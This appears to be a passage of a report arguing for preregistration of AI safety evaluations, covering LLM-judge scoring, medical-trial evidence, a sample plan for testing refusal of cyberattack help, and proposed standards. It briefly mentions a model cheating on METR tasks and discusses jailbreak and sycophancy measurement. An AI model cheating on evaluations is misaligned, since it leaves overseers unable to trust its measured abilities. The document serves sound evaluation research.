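A statistical correction can account for testing many metrics. The simplest one divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 metrics would have to pass at 0.25%. But readers can only check the correction if they know how many metrics the evaluator tried, and without a preregistration they usually have to trust the evaluator's count.

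The arithmetic also understates the problem because it accounts only for chance disagreement between metrics. Neither a larger sample nor a stricter test would close the 93-point gap between keyword matching and an LLM judge on the translation attack. An evaluator who picks the scorer after seeing both results can therefore choose which conclusion to report.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on both the models' labels and human ones. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about a third of the hypotheses, and labels from small models for about half. More accurate models produced fewer of these errors but did not eliminate them. They also found that a few models and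 a handful of reworded prompts were enough to make almost anything look statistically significant. Their tasks were not safety evaluations, but an LLM judge does the same kind of labelling when it classifies responses as harmful.

Researchers who test AI agents have more choices to make, since the transcript of a single run can fill hundreds of pages. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) lists the choice of judge model, rubric, statistics and unit of analysis, which could be a single action or a long chain of them. Each choice may be defensible, but together they can produce a finding that nobody else can reproduce.

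### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence that registration changes results comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two (8%) found one.

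Chance is very unlikely to explain a drop that large, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. For example, routine heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry funding was unrelated to whether a trial found a benefit.

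Registration doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes afterwards. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. They judged that 58 needed a correction letter, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. On average, trial reports included about five outcomes that were not in the plan and were not disclosed as additions. Registration made the switching detectable, but someone still had to check the reports against the plans.

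### What to fix in advance

A preregistration for a safety evaluation needs to settle every choice that could reverse the finding. The table gives a short example for a company that has retrained a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker who tries ten times gets harmful help on fewer requests after the retraining than before |
| Requests | 400, drawn at random from a private pool; both versions of the model receive the same ones |
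| Primary metric | Share of requests with at least one harmful response in ten |
| Scorer | A named and dated version of an LLM judge, with the full rubric attached; 4 or 5 on its five-point scale counts as harmful |
| Human check | Two people label 100 random responses from each version without knowing which version wrote them |
| Attempts | Ten per request, with the same prompt and a temperature of 1 |
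| Exclusions | None; failed calls are rerun up to three times, and empty responses count as harmless |
| Decision limit | The claim holds if the whole 95% interval for the change is below zero |
| Planned variations | One-shot rate; a cut-off of 3 instead of 4; a second judge from another developer |
| Deviations | A dated log with reasons, and the planned result next to any changed one |

The preregistered plan has to include the rubric word for word, because Zhang's experiment showed that rewording alone could move a model's harmful rate by 24 points. The plan should also name a replacement judge in case the provider withdraws the first one.

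Writing the plan lets the evaluator check whether the test is large enough. If the true rates are 20% before retraining and 12% after, 400 requests give a margin of error of about 5 points and roughly an 87% chance of meeting the decision limit. (Both versions answer the same requests, which should improve these odds.)

Now suppose the any-of-10 rate falls only from 20% to 17%, with an interval for the change of −8 to +2 points, while the one-shot rate falls clearly. The company could make the one-shot rate its headline if it had no plan, but under this plan it has to report that the test did not establish the claim. It can still add the one-shot result as a planned variation.

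*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, preregistered a more detailed plan that covered how to fill in missing values, how to code each paper's claims, and how two people would produce reference labels. It also tied each result that would count against a hypothesis to a specific commitment in the abstract. Safety evaluators could similarly draft a headline for every possible outcome before running the test.

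### What registration did in one study

Gringras's study of scaffolds is a useful test case because it has an unusually full record of deviations from its preregistered plan. Gringras registered the hypotheses, scorer and analysis before collecting data, and the paper lists nine points where the work departed from the plan at some stage. Gringras marks four as resolved because the current version follows the plan. The table shows the most relevant changes, including a change of questions, which Gringras registered in an addendum.

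| | Registered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of refusals | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Keywords in an earlier version, the judge in the current one |
| Sycophancy questions | 500 questions from a set on models' self-knowledge | Became a control test; 500 opinion questions replaced them |
| Models | Five | Six, with Mistral Large 2 added |
| Main statistical model | Mixed model with a separate effect for each question | Logistic regression with errors grouped by question |
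| Specification curve | About 1,000 to 2,000 specifications | 18 in the main curve and 384 in an exploratory one |

Preregistration helped most with the refusal scores. The plan named a judge, so keyword scoring was a visible departure from it, and DeepSeek's apparent loss of safety disappeared when Gringras used the judge as planned. Without a plan, keyword scoring would have looked like an ordinary choice of method, and the loss could have been accepted as a finding. The plan could not prevent the departure, though, and it does not show that the judge's labels are right.

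Preregistration also could not show that the sycophancy questions measured the wrong thing. One question was whether the model uses self-attention, a component of most language models, which has nothing to do with flattering a user. An evaluator could have followed the plan exactly and published 500 answers about computer science as a safety result. Gringras's reason for replacing the questions is obvious from the questions themselves, and Gringras published the results for both sets. Otherwise, a sceptic might suspect that early results prompted the change, because data collection had already begun.

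The plan also made failed predictions visible. Gringras registered a prediction for each of the four benchmarks, and only one came true, that the critic set-up would reduce sycophancy, which it did by 2.1 points. Gringras predicted that scaffolds would make no difference on TruthfulQA, but map-reduce cut accuracy there by 19 points. Without the registered prediction, Gringras could easily have presented that drop as expected.

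A registered test can still mislead. Gringras planned to test whether safety declines as scaffolds become more complex, and the result was overwhelmingly significant. But the safe rates, from the least to the most complex scaffold, were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. Nearly all of the decline comes from map-reduce, the most complex scaffold, so the data don't show that complexity generally makes models less safe. Gringras points this out, but a paper that reported only its registered tests would have omitted it.

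Researchers can still choose anything the plan leaves open. Gringras's registration did not specify whether the main analysis would include long-context prompts, and the study used only short ones, which left out a fifth of the planned combinations. Registration also did not reveal that answers had come from the wrong Gemini model or that a program had misread the word "I".

A second registration had less effect. It covered a follow-up experiment with 14,400 evaluations and called for new questions, but all 600 questions also appeared in the main study. Gringras did not run the registered tests or apply the registered exclusions, and calls the results purely descriptive. That label is accurate, and readers could not see why without the public plan.

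### Proposed rules

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most complete proposal. Its protocol has six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase and file a final report at the end of the sixth that explains every deviation from the plan. In between, they can run pilots and revise the plan as long as they record the changes.

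Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six cases. Five are existing studies that they fitted to it afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases suggest that the protocol can describe many kinds of evaluation, but they can't show whether using it from the start would change any findings.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST published the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The guidance is voluntary, and other governments were still citing the January draft in July.

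The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it asks evaluators to specify what they are measuring, and why, before they develop or run a test. It also asks them to use the same criteria, rubric and grader for every model, and to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

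These rules would prevent several of the reversals in earlier sections, but the guidance does not cover red-team tests, including automated tests of refusals, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It therefore does not apply to jailbreak success rates and refusal scores, which produce some of the largest reversals.

The network also allows evaluators to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, if they document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This is sensible when a rubric proves ambiguous, but it also lets evaluators adjust the rubric until their preferred model wins. Refining the rubric on pilot responses and freezing it before the main test would prevent such adjustments.

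Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a public tool that gathers scores from many sources and shows what information is missing. They applied it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing.

The framework includes preregistration, but the tool leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries. This keeps the tool practical, because it can fill in most of a card from published material without evaluators having to complete another form. However, a complete card could describe a metric the evaluator picked after seeing the results. A link to a registration would make a card much more informative, because readers could check whether the reported metric was the planned one.

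For red-teaming, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes working out before a test what its result could establish. Suppose a model's harm rate is either *p*ᵤ, which is too high, or *p*ₛ, which is acceptable. If *n* independent attempts produce no harm, the odds that the rate is the higher one are multiplied by

[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ.

The table shows how a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, changes the beliefs of someone who starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely.

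| Higher rate | Lower rate | Chance of the higher rate after 520 clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% |

The same test result with no failures is good evidence against a fairly common harm but almost worthless against a rare one. To cut the odds that the harm is present tenfold, an evaluator would need 458 prompts for the common harm and about 4,600 for the rare one. Kaur compares this to medicine, where the thalidomide disaster helped bring about registered trials large enough to support their claims.

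The choice of attack matters as well as the number of attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. These calculations assume independent attempts and a fixed scoring rule. They are a useful addition to a registration but don't replace it, because an evaluator could still change the scoring rule later.

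### What laboratories and governments commit to

Few evaluators make public commitments this specific. Major developers publish safety evaluations before releasing a model, and Kaur notes that they compare the results with those of earlier models or with established thresholds. Even with a threshold, a developer that can still choose the scorer or the number of attempts can pick the ones that give a favorable result. Carro and colleagues examined recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out.

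Outsiders can rarely compare a reported score with one from another organisation. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Honest differences in set-up could explain this, but outsiders can't tell unless the settings are reported.

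The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most guidance. According to Carro and colleagues, it requires developers who sign it to run valid, reproducible and state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant systemic risks. These requirements concern the quality of the tests, and on their own they don't show the public which metric a developer chose before it saw the scores.

Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute has the clearest record on preregistration. Carro and colleagues cite its 2024 statement that it uses preregistration to speed up evaluations while maintaining quality. Evaluators using the institute's *Transect* software, which helps people analyse long agent runs, define the categories of behaviour before a language model labels the transcript. The software then stores the model's settings and individual decisions. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge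 that this makes an analysis easier to inspect but doesn't show that the labels are correct. A list of categories fixed inside a tool is also a weaker commitment than a public plan, because outsiders can't see how many lists the evaluator tried.

Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that in August the White House had not released the framework, its metrics or a start date. The same month, NIST released a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Custom tests may suit an organisation's needs better than a standard benchmark, but they involve more choices, so a dated plan matters more.

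NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), may fill one of the gaps in the international guidance. It covers tests of uplift, which is how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something. The consultation opened in November and comments close on February 22, so any final rules are still some time away.

### Objections

Registration doesn't forbid exploration, though some researchers worry that it will discourage it. Gringras designed a comparison of multiple-choice and open answers only after the map-reduce results suggested that answer format might matter. Because the comparison wasn't in the original plan, Gringras labelled it exploratory and froze its design before collecting the data. It produced one of the study's most important findings. An evaluator with 1,000 requests could also explore freely on 300 and register a test on the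 other 700. The margin of error would be about 20% wider than with all 1,000, which seems acceptable for a result that readers can trust.

Registration takes work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a survey in which researchers reported more stress and longer projects, though they still recommended the practice overall. The UK institute, by contrast, says registration speeds up its work. Both are self-reports, and the difference may depend on whether a team can reuse one plan for many models.

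Reusable plans also help answer the objection that models change too fast. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study that tested 14 existing models under 11 configurations, then registered a rule for choosing future ones. The rule allowed only mid-tier chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, released after the registration date. The plan also fixed the datasets, settings, exclusions and thresholds. Six models later met the rule.

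This design removes a common doubt about registration, that the researchers had already seen the results, because nobody could have run the analysis on models that did not exist. A safety team could do the same by registering one test for every model it releases in the next year. The scorer is the weak point, because a judge that works well on today's models may make new kinds of mistakes on later ones. The plan would therefore need a new human check of the judge's scores for each release.

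The need for secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because a public list of dangerous requests could help attackers, and developers could train their models on it. Carro and colleagues allow private registration with a trusted third party or review board. An evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. An auditor can later check that the plan matches the code. But an evaluator could publish codes for ten plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so the registry needs to show every plan an organisation has filed. The claim, metric and decision limit can usually be public even if the requests have to stay secret.

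A plan can also commit an evaluator to a bad metric. Examples include Gringras's sycophancy questions and METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure, which may have understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. METR published the results under both that rule and others, and explained why it trusted none of them. Evaluators who discover a flaw in a registered metric can do the same, so that readers see how much changing the metric matters. They can avoid some of these cases by having someone outside the team read the questions and a few pilot responses before they finalize the plan.

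Enforcement is the hardest problem. In 2025, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams noted that AI research venues did not require preregistration, and that workshops on it at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 had attracted few submissions. Registering an evaluation does not protect anyone if the developer can withhold a bad result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

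Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to set the metrics themselves, under standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a favourable auditor. The public would see a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full version. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They also suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy.

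An auditor who chooses a metric after seeing the scores can pick the one that gives the result they prefer, so auditors need to record a dated plan before testing too. Buyers could start enforcing this before any law requires it, by refusing to count a safety result towards a contract unless the developer or auditor registered the test beforehand and reported its outcome.
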